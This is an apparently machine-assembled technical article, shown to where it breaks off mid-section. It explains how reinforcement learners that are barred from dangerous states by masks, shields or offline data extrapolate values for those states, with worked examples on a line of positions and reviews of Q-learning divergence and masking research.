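# How reinforcement learners generalize about dangerous states they are never allowed to enter

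## What a learner knows about states it has never entered

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, improves by trial and error. The learner acts in an environment, observes what happens, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. Engineers use it for games, robots and autonomous vehicles. The learner ordinarily finds out that an action is bad by taking it, which is a problem where mistakes do serious damage, such as when a car drives off a cliff. So engineers keep the learner out of the dangerous part of its environment during training. A human overseer may intercept its actions, a program may remove certain actions from its options, or the learner may never act at all and instead study records of what careful people did.

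Protection that keeps a learner out of dangerous states also leaves it with no experience of them when training ends. The functions it has learned still return outputs for those states. If the protection later fails or someone removes it, the learner acts on those outputs, and whether it stays out of danger depends on where they came from.

### States, actions and values

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets the problem up in the usual way, as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a distribution over starting states, a transition rule $T(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 7.29. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the learner's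 rule for choosing actions, and the goal is a policy that collects as much discounted reward as possible.

Many algorithms get there by estimating a value function $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right],$$

which splits the value of an action into its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Q-learning turns the equation into an update. After each recorded transition $(s,a,r,s')$ the learner moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target:

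$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right).$$

The learner picks the action with the highest estimated value. Other methods train the policy directly by raising the probability of actions that preceded high returns.

The target in this update includes the learner's own estimate for the next state, a practice known as bootstrapping. The update changes the estimate only for the pair $(s,a)$ that the learner tried. But the maximum on the right is taken over the estimates for every action at $s'$, including actions never tried there, so an error in the estimate for an untried action can spread to the estimates for tried ones.

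When a problem is small, the learner can keep a table with one value estimate per state-action pair. For larger problems it uses function approximation, in which a neural network with shared parameters represents all the values, so learning about one state changes the estimates for others. The state-action pairs that occur in the training data with non-zero probability make up the data support. Estimates for pairs outside the support may be arbitrarily bad, and Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. They point out that a learner free to explore corrects such errors. If it overrates an unfamiliar action, it tries the action and lowers its estimate. A learner that cannot collect the missing data never makes this correction.

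### How a region goes unexperienced

The barred region is the set of states and actions that the learner may not experience, and a blocker is anything that stops a dangerous action before it takes effect. What the learner's records contain depends on how it is kept out of the barred region.

Silent blocking gives the learner the least information about dangerous states. An action mask blocks actions silently by removing the dangerous ones from the learner's options before it chooses. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute such a mask from a formal safety specification and a rough model of the environment. They note that this amounts to giving the learner a different MDP without the unsafe actions. The learner's training data then contain no dangerous actions and no hint that any existed.

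A blocker can also sit after the learner and replace a dangerous proposal with a safe action. What the learner then learns depends on what the system records, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four schemes. If the system records the safe action it executed, the learner again has no data on the dangerous one. In what the paper calls the naive scheme, the system records the learner's original proposal with the reward and next state that the substitute produced, which makes the dangerous action look as harmless as the substitute. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that under this scheme an unsafe action may well be part of the learner's best policy, so the blocker has to stay on permanently.

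The other two schemes add a boundary penalty, a negative reward that the learner receives for proposing an action that the blocker stops. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) did this with a human overseer watching Atari games, who replaced both the catastrophic action and the reward that followed. Such a penalty adds a row of data at the edge of the barred region, with a made-up reward and a next state on the safe side. No data comes from further inside the region. Krasowski and colleagues' fourth scheme logs two rows, one for the punished proposal and one for the safe action that replaced it. Only six of the 21 general-purpose methods they tabulate train with a penalty.

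In offline reinforcement learning there may be no blocker, because the learner trains on a fixed dataset that someone else collected and never interacts with the environment before deployment. Levine and colleagues give the example of treatment histories, which record the actions physicians chose. Physicians do not prescribe lethal doses, so the records contain none. The records also lack treatments that were too expensive, were out of fashion, or had not occurred to anyone, and the learner cannot tell from the records alone which treatments are missing because they are dangerous. To improve on the physicians, though, it must sometimes depart from what they did. This requires answering what Levine and colleagues call counterfactual queries, which are questions about courses of action that the data do not show.

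### Why permitted experience cannot settle the question

Suppose two environments, $M_1$ and $M_2$, have the same states, actions, starting distribution and blocker. Every permitted state-action pair has the same reward and transition probabilities in both. The environments differ only in the barred region, which is fatal in $M_1$ and full of reward in $M_2$.

The probability of any recorded trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at each step, by the probability that the learner and blocker together produce the executed action and by the probability of the next state. These factors all concern permitted pairs, so they are the same in $M_1$ and $M_2$. The rewards match too, including any penalties, because the same blocker issues them. What the learner does at each step depends only on its past records and its random numbers, so by induction over steps the whole training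 run, including the final table or network, has the same distribution in both environments. Collecting more data of the same kind does not change this. The trained learner is therefore as likely to enter the region in $M_1$, where it would die, as in $M_2$, where it should enter to collect the reward.

If a learner avoids the barred region, the permitted transitions alone cannot explain why. The avoidance also depends on the learner's initialization, architecture or algorithm, or on outside information such as a penalty, a label or a prior model.

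Researchers have made this underdetermination argument in several settings. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020) defines an identifying state-action pair as one at which two MDPs differ in reward or transitions, and counts data as identifiable only if they include such a pair for every two candidate MDPs. Barring the learner from a region removes from its data the pairs that would have identified the rewards and transitions there. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies the argument to policy evaluation and concludes that if the data never cover a state, they do not determine a unique value for any policy that reaches that state with non-zero probability.

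A three-state example shows that the argument holds even for a learner with every other advantage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) and *Hybrid RL* (2022) each give a version. The learner starts in state A and can go left to B or right to C. In B every action gives a reward of 1. In C one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and the two candidate environments differ only in which action gives the reward. The data never cover C. Suppose the learner knows the correct value function for each candidate. Both functions assign the same value to left and right at A, because a learner that knew which action to take in C would do equally well there. A tie-break can therefore send the learner to C, where it has to guess. Even infinite data from A and B would not help, though going left would have been safe in either environment.

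In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the learner has tried neither. It may miss the high reward if it avoids an untried action, but trying one may cause an irreversible disaster. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) had earlier studied learners that can consult a mentor, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They proved that in general an algorithm either keeps asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

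Alshiekh and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that their shield never interferes without cause. They take an arbitrary refused action and construct another MDP that fits both the history so far and the shield's rough model, and in which permitting the action would risk a violation whatever the learner did next. The shield can refuse an action nobody has tried because its designers supplied a specification and a model, neither of which the learner gets in the silent case.

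The argument shows that good behavior in barred regions needs some source other than permitted experience, not that learners will behave badly there. Real environments are not built by an adversary, and dangerous states often resemble nearby states that are already unpleasant, so a learner that generalizes across similar states might well get them right. Saunders and colleagues allow for this when they write that a learner without prior knowledge will not avoid a catastrophic action unless it has tried that action or a similar one. But someone has to assume which states are similar, and that assumption can mislead the learner.

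A penalty, by contrast, does carry information about the barred region, but only about what the blocker refuses. An overcautious blocker that penalizes steps into a harmless corridor produces the same records as a correct blocker that penalizes steps into a lethal one.

### The tabular case

In tabular Q-learning, the values of state-action pairs absent from the learner's data come from the table's initial entries. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a fixed batch of transitions converges to the optimal values of a second MDP built from that batch. For each pair $(s,a)$ in the batch, the second MDP uses the observed frequencies of next states. For any other pair, it sends the learner to an extra terminal state with a reward equal to the table's initial value for $(s,a)$.

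The update changes the entry for a state-action pair only when the learner samples a transition for that pair. If a pair has no transitions, its entry never changes from its initial value. The learner therefore treats the untried action as a transition to a terminal state, with a reward equal to that initial value. The programmer chose this value, usually by setting it to zero without thinking about it.

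Bootstrapping spreads the invented value of entering the barred region to the states that lead there. If that value is high, those states get high values too, and the learner comes to favour paths towards a step it can never take. Krasowski and colleagues describe how a mask can prevent this spread during training by restricting the maximum in the target to permitted actions. But the barred action's own value is never updated, so it is still in the table if the mask is later removed.

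### Eleven positions on a line

Suppose a learner moves along a line of positions numbered 0 to 10. Positions 8, 9 and 10 are deadly, with a true value of −100, and a mask keeps the learner out of them throughout training. In each episode, the learner either stays where it is or moves one step, receives the reward for its resulting position, and the episode ends. The value of an action is therefore just the reward of the position it leads to.

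In case A, the reward at position $x$ is $x$, so it rises towards the danger. In case B, the reward is $7 - x$, so it falls towards the danger. The learner keeps its values in a table that starts at zero, and it trains until every permitted value is correct. The mask is then removed while the learner is at 7. It can step back to 6, stay, or enter 8, whose value in the table is still zero.

| | Estimate for 6 | Estimate for 7 | Estimate for 8 | What the learner does |
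|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 6 | 7 | 0 | stays at 7 |
| Case B | 1 | 0 | 0 | steps back to 6 |
| Case A, every reward lowered by 10 | −4 | −3 | 0 | enters 8 |
| Case B, every reward lowered by 10 | −9 | −10 | 0 | enters 8 |

With the original rewards, the learner stays out of 8 in both cases, which an observer might take as a sign that it has learned to be careful. Lowering every reward by 10 keeps the permitted positions in the same order, leaves the deadly ones far worse than all of them, and doesn't change the best policy. But the learner now enters 8 in both cases, because its value for 8 was never updated from zero, and zero is now the highest value among its options.

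*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) studies this effect in general. In a task that goes on indefinitely, adding a constant $b$ to every reward raises every true value by $b/(1-\gamma)$, so the ranking of actions does not change. The learner's initial estimates stay the same, so a positive shift makes them pessimistic relative to the true values. Untried actions then look poor, and the learner avoids them. A negative shift makes the initial estimates optimistic, and the learner seeks out untried actions. On the line, lowering rewards by 10 has the same effect as leaving them unchanged and starting the table at +10.

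Sun and colleagues used the optimistic version to improve exploration in a grid world where the only reward was +1 at a far corner. With a negative shift, Q-learning explored better than a standard method that counts visits. An engineer who wants faster exploration therefore has a good reason to subtract a constant from the rewards, but when a mask bars the learner from a region, the same step makes the values in the table favor that region.

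How the system logs blocked actions also affects what the learner learns about 8. Suppose that instead of using a mask, the blocker replaces each attempted step into 8 with staying at 7, and the system logs the proposed step under the naive scheme. The system then updates the entry for entering 8 with the reward of position 7. In case A, the learner ends up exactly indifferent between staying at 7 and dying at 8.

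### Robust and accidental avoidance

A learner that stays out of a barred region on the day of the test may do so for a reason that will hold, or because a zero happened to be smaller than a seven. To separate the two, call avoidance robust if it survives the following changes, none of which makes the region any less dangerous:

- a new random seed, which changes the initial parameters and the order of the data;
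- a change of reward scale, meaning a multiplication or shift of the rewards that leaves the best policy as it was;
- a change of incentive on the permitted side, such as the change from case B to case A;
- continued training on permitted experience after the learner has first come to avoid the region.

Avoidance that fails any of these is accidental.

The random seed may also affect how a learner behaves in states it has never entered. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) stress-tested models that had performed equally well on data like their training data. In every application the paper examined, choices as arbitrary as the random seed made the models' behavior diverge, with some doing well where others did badly. So when one trained learner avoids a barred region, that is weak evidence about its training method, and another learner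 trained the same way may enter the region. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) traces the problem to the training objective, which measures error only on data from the training distribution and leaves performance on other data unspecified. The states inside a barred region fall outside that distribution.

A learner's avoidance can be robust without being correct. A learner that refuses everything unfamiliar can pass all four tests, but by the underdetermination argument it will also refuse harmless places that its blocker happened to close off. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much of value the blocked places contain.

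The zero-initialized table on the line passes the first checks. It has no random initial parameters, it stays out of position 8 under both incentives, and further training on permitted positions never changes the entry for 8. It fails only when the rewards are shifted, so a designer who skipped that test would have concluded that the learner was safe. A boundary penalty of −100 on the step from 7 to 8 would fix the problem, since the penalty shifts with the other rewards and no later update overwrites it. A neural network might not keep this protection, because every update at a permitted position can also change the estimate for position 8.

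## How a value network fills in the states it has no data for

A value network uses the same weights for every position, so training it on the permitted positions, 0 to 7, also determines its estimates for deadly positions such as 8. On the line, values equal rewards, so this is ordinary curve fitting. Longer tasks are more complicated because bootstrapping trains the network partly on its own estimates for unseen actions.

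### What a trained network outputs beyond its data

Most value networks consist of layers of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Plotted against a single input, each unit's output is flat on one side of a kink and slopes on the other. A network with one layer of these units adds these bent lines together, so its output continues as a straight line past the last kink.

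How soon that happens depends on training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the outputs of trained ReLU networks became linear almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. Straight lines fitted to the outputs along directions leading away from the origin always had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. This held for networks of different depths, widths and learning rates. Their proof covers a narrower case, a two-layer ReLU network that minimizes squared error in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, where the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and trains in infinitesimally small steps. The slope of its output approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ at distance $t$ from the origin. Networks of tanh units, which level off at both ends, extrapolated well only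 when the target function was itself a tanh curve.

A network that extrapolates in a straight line can still get the slope wrong. Xu and colleagues proved that a network recovers a linear function everywhere if its training data cover all directions from the origin. When they held one input constant during training, or restricted some inputs to one sign, the errors outside the training range were much larger. A blocker can leave similar gaps in the data. For example, a learner controlling a car may have plenty of data at high speed and plenty near a cliff edge, but none at high speed near a cliff edge.

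The line of eleven positions nevertheless meets the conditions of one of Xu and colleagues' results. They prove that the idealized network reproduces a linear function of one input everywhere if the training data include a point and its mirror image, such as 0.5 and −0.5. Suppose the engineer subtracts the average, 3.5, from both the positions and the rewards, a common preprocessing step. The permitted positions then run from −3.5 to 3.5, and in case A the rewards equal the positions. The network therefore outputs 8 for position 8 once the 3.5 is added back. This is more than the 7 for staying put, so the learner enters. In case B the network outputs −1, and the learner steps back to 6. The network continues the permitted trend without error, but that trend ends at position 7.

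When networks take high-dimensional inputs, such as images, their outputs often drift instead towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports this drift across eight datasets of images and text, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. The constant was close to what the paper calls the optimal constant solution, which is the best single answer a network could give if it had to ignore its input. For squared error, the usual loss for value networks, this is the average training label.

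Kang and colleagues trace the drift toward a constant prediction to a weakening signal inside the network. A trained network's weight matrices respond mostly to a few directions that the training inputs share. Unfamiliar inputs align less with those directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. The accumulated biases are close to the optimal constant solution, which is the single fixed output that minimizes average training loss.

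If the learner has visited all eight permitted positions equally often, the average reward is 3.5 in both cases. A network that reverts fully to this average values position 8 at 3.5. In case A, the learner stays at position 7 because the reward there is 7. In case B, the permitted options are worth only 1 and 0, so the learner enters position 8.

| How the learner fills in position 8 | Case A: reward rises towards the danger | Case B: reward falls towards the danger |
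|---|---|---|
| Table that starts at zero | 0, stays at 7 | 0, steps back to 6 |
| Linear extrapolation | 8, enters 8 | −1, steps back to 6 |
| Reversion to the average | 3.5, stays at 7 | 3.5, enters 8 |

Position 8 is worth −100 in every case, but no learner in the table has any information about that value. The two network rules give opposite results in both cases. Which rule applies may depend on something as incidental as the sensor. A learner that receives its position as a number is closer to the setting of Xu and colleagues, and one that receives camera images of the line is closer to the setting of Kang and colleagues. Assuming full reversion one step beyond the data is a simplification, because the drift is gradual and an image of position 8 might look much like an image of position 7.

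The table and the network rules fail different tests. Lowering every reward by 10 sent the learner with the table into the dangerous state, state 8. A network fitted to the lowered rewards makes the same decisions as before, because its estimate for state 8 also falls by 10, to −2 or −11 under linear extrapolation, depending on the incentive, and to −6.5 under reversion. But each network rule enters state 8 under one of the two incentives, while the learner with the table stayed out under both before the rewards were lowered. By the standard of robust avoidance, all three avoid state 8 only by accident when they avoid it.

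### When reverting to the average is cautious

A model whose predictions revert to a constant on unfamiliar inputs can act cautiously even if nobody designed a detector for such inputs. Kang and colleagues trained a model to predict the reward for each possible response to an image. The reward was 1 for naming the right one of ten classes, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. The average reward for naming any given class across the training images is therefore $(1 - 9 \times 4)/10 = -3.5$. As they added noise to the images, the predictions drifted towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the model abstained more often. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images almost never abstained, because its predictions revert to the average of its training labels, which never include abstaining.

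This caution depends on the training data containing the bad outcomes. If a blocker had silently stopped every wrong guess during data collection, every recorded guess would have earned 1, and so would the average guess. The same drift would then make the model guess on exactly the images it could not recognize. A learner kept out of danger is in this position, because the records of its bolder actions include only the times when they did no harm.

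The drift also has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered images to fool a digit classifier, its outputs moved further from the constant. One kind of speckled noise had the same effect on a model that estimated people's ages from photographs. The model predicted higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. A dangerous state could trigger a learned feature in the same way, and if that feature usually goes with reward, the value estimate will rise. Kang and colleagues do not yet know which kinds of unfamiliar input produce the drift, and they left Q-learning to future work.

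### Close to the data and inside gaps

A value network's estimates might be trustworthy a short distance from the data. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, using a task where the learner moves along a line from −10 to 10, up to one unit per step, and gets more reward the closer it is to the right-hand end. They trained value networks on datasets with different gaps and found that errors tended to be low inside or near the convex hull of the data (the set of all weighted averages of data points) and grew further outside it.

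Li and colleagues support this with a theorem about the same kind of idealized two-layer network that Xu and colleagues analyzed. They also assume that training targets stay fairly stable during each round of value estimation. If $x$ is an unseen state-action pair, $x_0$ the nearest pair in the data and $d$ the distance between them, then

$$|Q(x) - Q(x_0)| \le C\left(\sqrt{\min(\|x\|, \|x_0\|)\, d} + 2d\right)$$

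for some constant $C$. Inside the convex hull $d$ cannot exceed the width of the dataset, whereas outside it has no such limit. In three simulated robot tasks, the measured differences did grow with distance in roughly this way.

The inequality describes only the network, though, and does not include the true value of $x$. If the true value changes smoothly, an estimate close to that of the nearest data point is a good one, and the reward did rise smoothly in the walks of Li and colleagues. At a cliff edge, the true value changes abruptly, so an estimate close to its neighbor's is badly wrong, and a tighter bound makes that error more certain.

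Interpolation can be as misleading as extrapolation. Suppose the only deadly position on the line is 4, and the data cover 0 to 3 and 5 to 10. Position 4 now lies inside the convex hull of the data. In case A, positions 3 and 5 have values of 3 and 5, so a network that interpolates well gives position 4 a value of 4, and a learner at position 3 steps into it. Case B reverses the incentive. Positions 3 and 5 have values of 4 and 2, so the network gives position 4 a value of 3, and a learner arriving from position 5 steps into it.

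Li and colleagues took a dataset in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, and deleted the data from two small areas on the route to the goal. Three leading offline algorithms did much worse when trained on the reduced dataset. Their own algorithm, which lets the policy depart from the data by a limited distance, kept most of its performance because the robot could walk across the missing areas. This was safe because those areas were ordinary floor. If the data had been missing because the operators knew of a pit there, the dataset would have looked the same and the robot would have walked into the pit.

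*Arithmetic Actor Heads and Training Stabilization for Out-of-Distribution Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spells out what a guarantee would need. It compares a trained policy with a reference policy at distance $d$ beyond the data. Three things contribute to the error: the error $\delta$ at the boundary, the mismatch $\varepsilon$ in slope there, and the drift of the slopes afterwards. In one dimension this gives

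$$\text{error} \le \delta + \varepsilon d + \tfrac{1}{2} L d^2,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the slopes of the two policies can change between the boundary and the unseen point. The same calculus applies to values. For a network that extrapolates linearly in case A, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both zero at position 7. Its estimate at 8 is 8 and the truth is −100, an error of 108 at distance 1, so the bound holds only if $L$ is at least 216. On the permitted positions the slope never changes at all. An engineer who estimated $L$ from the data would get zero, and the paper itself acknowledges that its smoothness assumption has to cover the unseen segment.

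The shape of the data coverage matters as well as its extent. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that how an offline learner generalizes depends on whether the coverage gives its values a structure that matches the symmetries of the true solution.

### How the maximum spreads an invented value

In tasks longer than one step, the Q-learning target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ uses the network's estimates for untried actions. Some of these estimates are too high and others too low, and taking the maximum favors the ones that are too high. The target is therefore too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten untried actions have the same true value, and the network's errors for them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates exceeds the true value by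 1.54 on average. With a hundred actions, the average excess is 2.51.

When actions are continuous quantities such as motor torques, the learner cannot compare them all. Many algorithms instead follow the gradient of $Q$, the direction in which the estimate rises fastest, and this can lead them away from the data. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies policies that turn random noise into an action in several steps, guided by the value network's gradient. The paper compares ways of computing this gradient, and the one that queried the network outside the data produced the actions least like those in the dataset. These actions did not perform well, so the paper concludes that they exploit errors in the value network.

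Bootstrapping then carries the error backwards, even when all the recorded rewards and transitions are correct. Suppose only the last step in a chain of states brings any reward, and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the network assigns a value of 100 to an untried action at the end, the recorded step before it gets a value of 99, the one before that gets 98, and a step a hundred transitions away still gets about 37.

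If overrated actions are available at every state, the errors add up. An excess of 1 in every target has the same effect as an extra reward of 1 at every step, and raises the values by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Frictional Q-Learning*, point out that the theoretical limit on extrapolation error grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, even for methods that keep the policy close to the data. Going from $\gamma = 0.9$ to $\gamma = 0.99$ multiplies that limit by 100, so a learner that plans further ahead has weaker guarantees about what it has never seen.

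Kim and Lee also consider the direction in which an action departs from the data. They treat the recorded actions in each state as points on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the full action space, and assume that errors grow more slowly along the surface than away from it. Their algorithm therefore steers the policy along the surface. This addresses erratic estimates more than danger, because a blocked action can also lie on the surface. For example, if a careful driver used only light throttle, full throttle lies further along the same surface.

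Several remedies act on the maximum itself. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) removes it from training. The learner estimates the value of the policy that collected the data, which requires only recorded actions, and picks the highest-valued action only once, at deployment. Because that choice still compares recorded actions with unseen ones, the method adds a term that ranks the recorded actions higher. Together, these changes reduced overestimation by orders of magnitude, which suggests that most of the excess came from repeated maximization. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps an estimated next action in the target but chooses one about which the network is less uncertain. Conservative Q-learning, another popular remedy, lowers the estimates for unseen actions.

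### When the error feeds on itself

The errors so far stay finite. In a network they can also grow without limit, because an update to one estimate moves the others.

For one recorded transition, let $Q$ be the estimate for the recorded pair and $Q'$ the estimate for the highest-valued action at the next state, an action that does not appear in the data. The gap between target and estimate is $e = r + \gamma Q' - Q$. A full update moves $Q$ by $e$, to the target. But $Q'$ depends on the same weights, so it moves too. If it moves 1.05 times as far as $Q$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target moves by $0.99 \times 1.05\,e = 1.0395\,e$. Since $Q$ now equals the old target, this is also the new gap, about 4 percent larger than before the update.

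After 100 such updates the gap is about 48 times its original size, and $Q$ has moved by nearly 1,200 times the original gap. The data consist of the same single transition throughout, and its reward is correct.

The gap grows if each update moves the unseen estimate more than $1/\gamma$ times as far as the recorded one, which is 1.0101 times here. If both move equally far, a step size of 1 shrinks the gap by 1 percent per update and the values settle. More generally, each update multiplies the gap by $1 + \alpha(\gamma\kappa - 1)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\kappa$ is the unseen estimate's movement divided by the recorded one's. This factor exceeds 1 when $\kappa > 1/\gamma$, so a smaller step size changes how fast the gap grows or shrinks, but not which of the two happens.

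A negative gap would drive both estimates down, just as a positive gap drives them up. But the target uses the maximum estimate at the next state, so once $Q'$ falls below the estimate for another action, that action replaces it in the target and the fall stops. A rising $Q'$ remains the maximum, so its growth can continue. Runaway values therefore tend to increase, which makes unseen actions look attractive.

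Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, work this feedback out for full networks and datasets, and call it self-excitation. They measure how strongly an update at one input moves the output at another with the neural tangent kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $\theta$ its weights. The ratio of 1.05 in the example is the kernel between the unseen pair and the recorded pair, divided by the kernel of the recorded pair with itself. For a whole dataset, let $X$ be the recorded pairs and $X^*$ the next states with their highest-valued actions. The errors then evolve according to the matrix

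$$A = \gamma\, G(X^*, X) - G(X,X),$$

where each $G$ collects the kernel values between two sets of inputs. If any eigenvalue of $A$ has a positive real part, the values diverge. With a single transition, this is the condition that the ratio exceed $1/\gamma$.

Yue and colleagues tested the theory's predictions in experiments. In one run of a two-layer network trained with plain gradient descent, they used the values from steps 450 to 500 to calculate that the estimates would become infinite at step 605, and the network broke down at that step. For a three-layer network trained with Adam, a more common training method, they predicted that the values would grow with the cube of time, which matched their experiments.

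A ratio well above 1 is easy to reach. Yue and colleagues measured how updating a wide two-layer ReLU network at the point (0.1, 0.2) affects its output across a two-dimensional input space. The output at the distant point (4, 4) moved about 4.5 times as much as the output at the updated point. Because the network is nearly linear far from the data, an update near the origin changes its slope there, and the change in output grows with distance.

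This leverage favors extreme actions. In the experiments, the action with the highest estimate always moved to the edge of the action range during training and stayed there. A blocker will often bar that same part of the range, since careful operators tend to avoid actions like full throttle or the largest dose. The learner can therefore come to favor dangerous actions only because they are at the edge.

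The analysis assumes that the highest-valued actions and the direction of the kernel eventually stabilize. Yue and colleagues observed this in all their environments but could not fully explain it. The analysis also leaves out the slowly updated copy of the network that many algorithms use to compute their targets, and it does not cover learners that keep collecting data.

It does point to a remedy, layer normalization, which rescales the signals within each layer to a common size. In the two-dimensional test, an update's influence then peaked at the updated point and faded with distance. Yue and colleagues also trained standard offline algorithms on 1 percent of the usual data for nine simulated robot tasks. Layer normalization raised the total score of conservative Q-learning from 50 to 300 and another popular algorithm's from 70 to 228. It made little difference when the algorithms had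 all the data.

Layer normalization stabilizes the estimates for unseen actions but adds no information about them. A normalized network trained on the line would still learn only from the rewards at positions 0 to 7, so its estimate for position 8 could be stable but wrong.

### Three experiments with a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues showed how much damage extrapolation error does even in a task without a barred region. They used Hopper, a simulation in which a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. The algorithm, DDPG, trains a value network together with a policy network that learns to choose the actions with the highest estimated value. In each experiment, one DDPG learner trained offline on transitions that another, the behavioral learner, had collected.

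In the first experiment, called final buffer, the behavioral learner trained for a million steps with strong random noise added to its actions. The offline learner then trained on everything the behavioral learner had experienced. In the concurrent experiment, both learners trained at the same time on the same growing record, but only the behavioral learner chose actions. In the imitation experiment, a fully trained learner served as an expert and recorded a million transitions.

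The offline learner performed much worse than the behavioral learner in all three experiments, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both learners used the same algorithm on identical data. The offline learner still performed much worse in every trial, while the behavioral learner's value estimates remained highly stable. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the difference between the learners' initial policies was enough to cause this. When the behavioral learner overestimated an action, it tried the action, and the disappointing result was added to the shared data. The offline learner overestimated other actions, which were never tried, so the shared data didn't correct its errors.

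Greater variety in the data did not solve the problem either. The final buffer contained a wide range of states and actions, but the value estimates were still highly unstable. Fujimoto and colleagues name two causes of extrapolation error besides missing data. A finite sample can misrepresent how likely each next state is, and training weights each transition by how often it occurs in the data rather than by how often the new policy would encounter it.

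The data in the imitation experiment most resembles what a careful operator would record. It contained only competent behavior, so the offline learner had no evidence that other actions were worse. The learner soon assigned higher values to actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged rapidly, and it failed to learn the task.

### What a blocker takes away from an online learner

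Online learners make the same errors but rely on experience to correct them. Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *For SALE*, were surprised to find extrapolation error in online training when they enlarged the part of the value network's input that depends on the action. On a simulated four-legged robot task, performance improved overall but had large dips, which coincided with jumps in the value estimates. They fixed this with clipping, in which the learner tracks the range of values it assigns to state-action pairs in its data and confines the next-state estimate in each target to that range. Clipping can be this simple because it only has to keep the values steady until the learner has tried the overrated actions and corrected its estimates of them.

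A learner can't correct its estimate of a barred action by trying it. Suppose a learner with a silent blocker overrates the step from 7 to 8. The system records only the substitute action, so the learner gets no evidence against its estimate and proposes the step again. It keeps testing and improving its estimates for the permitted positions, as an online learner does, but it learns about the barred ones offline. Getting better at the permitted positions is therefore no sign that its estimates for the barred ones are improving.

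If the maximum in the target includes blocked actions, the overestimate also spreads to the permitted steps that lead towards 7, as it does in a table. Clipping the next-state estimates in the targets to the highest value in the data limits how attractive the edge of the barred region can become. It does not lower the estimate for 8 below the estimates for the permitted positions, so it does not make the learner avoid 8.

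If the learner takes the maximum over permitted actions only, its estimate for position 8 never enters a target, so that estimate cannot contribute to the feedback loop. Updates at permitted positions can still change the estimate, and the learner will act on the resulting value once someone removes the mask.

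## What a policy learns when dangerous actions are silently blocked

A Q-learner that has never entered position 8 still acts on its estimate of what 8 is worth. Policy-gradient methods choose actions without comparing such estimates. They train a network that outputs a score $z_a(s)$, called a logit, for each action $a$ in state $s$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

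$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{z_a(s)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b(s)}}.$$

The update makes an action more probable if it turns out better than expected and less probable if it turns out worse. The learner never sees the result of a silently blocked action, so what happens to that action's logit depends on whether the blocker acts before or after the learner chooses. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) calls a mask a pre-shield and a blocker that replaces the learner's choice a post-shield. A mask leaves the blocked action's logit alone. A post-shield can lower the logit, but for reasons that may be unrelated to danger.

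### The logit that masking leaves alone

A mask replaces the logit of each blocked action with a large negative number, such as $-10^8$, so the softmax gives the action practically no probability. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works out the effect on training in a single-step task with four actions. All four logits start at 1, every action earns a reward of 1, and the learner samples the first action.

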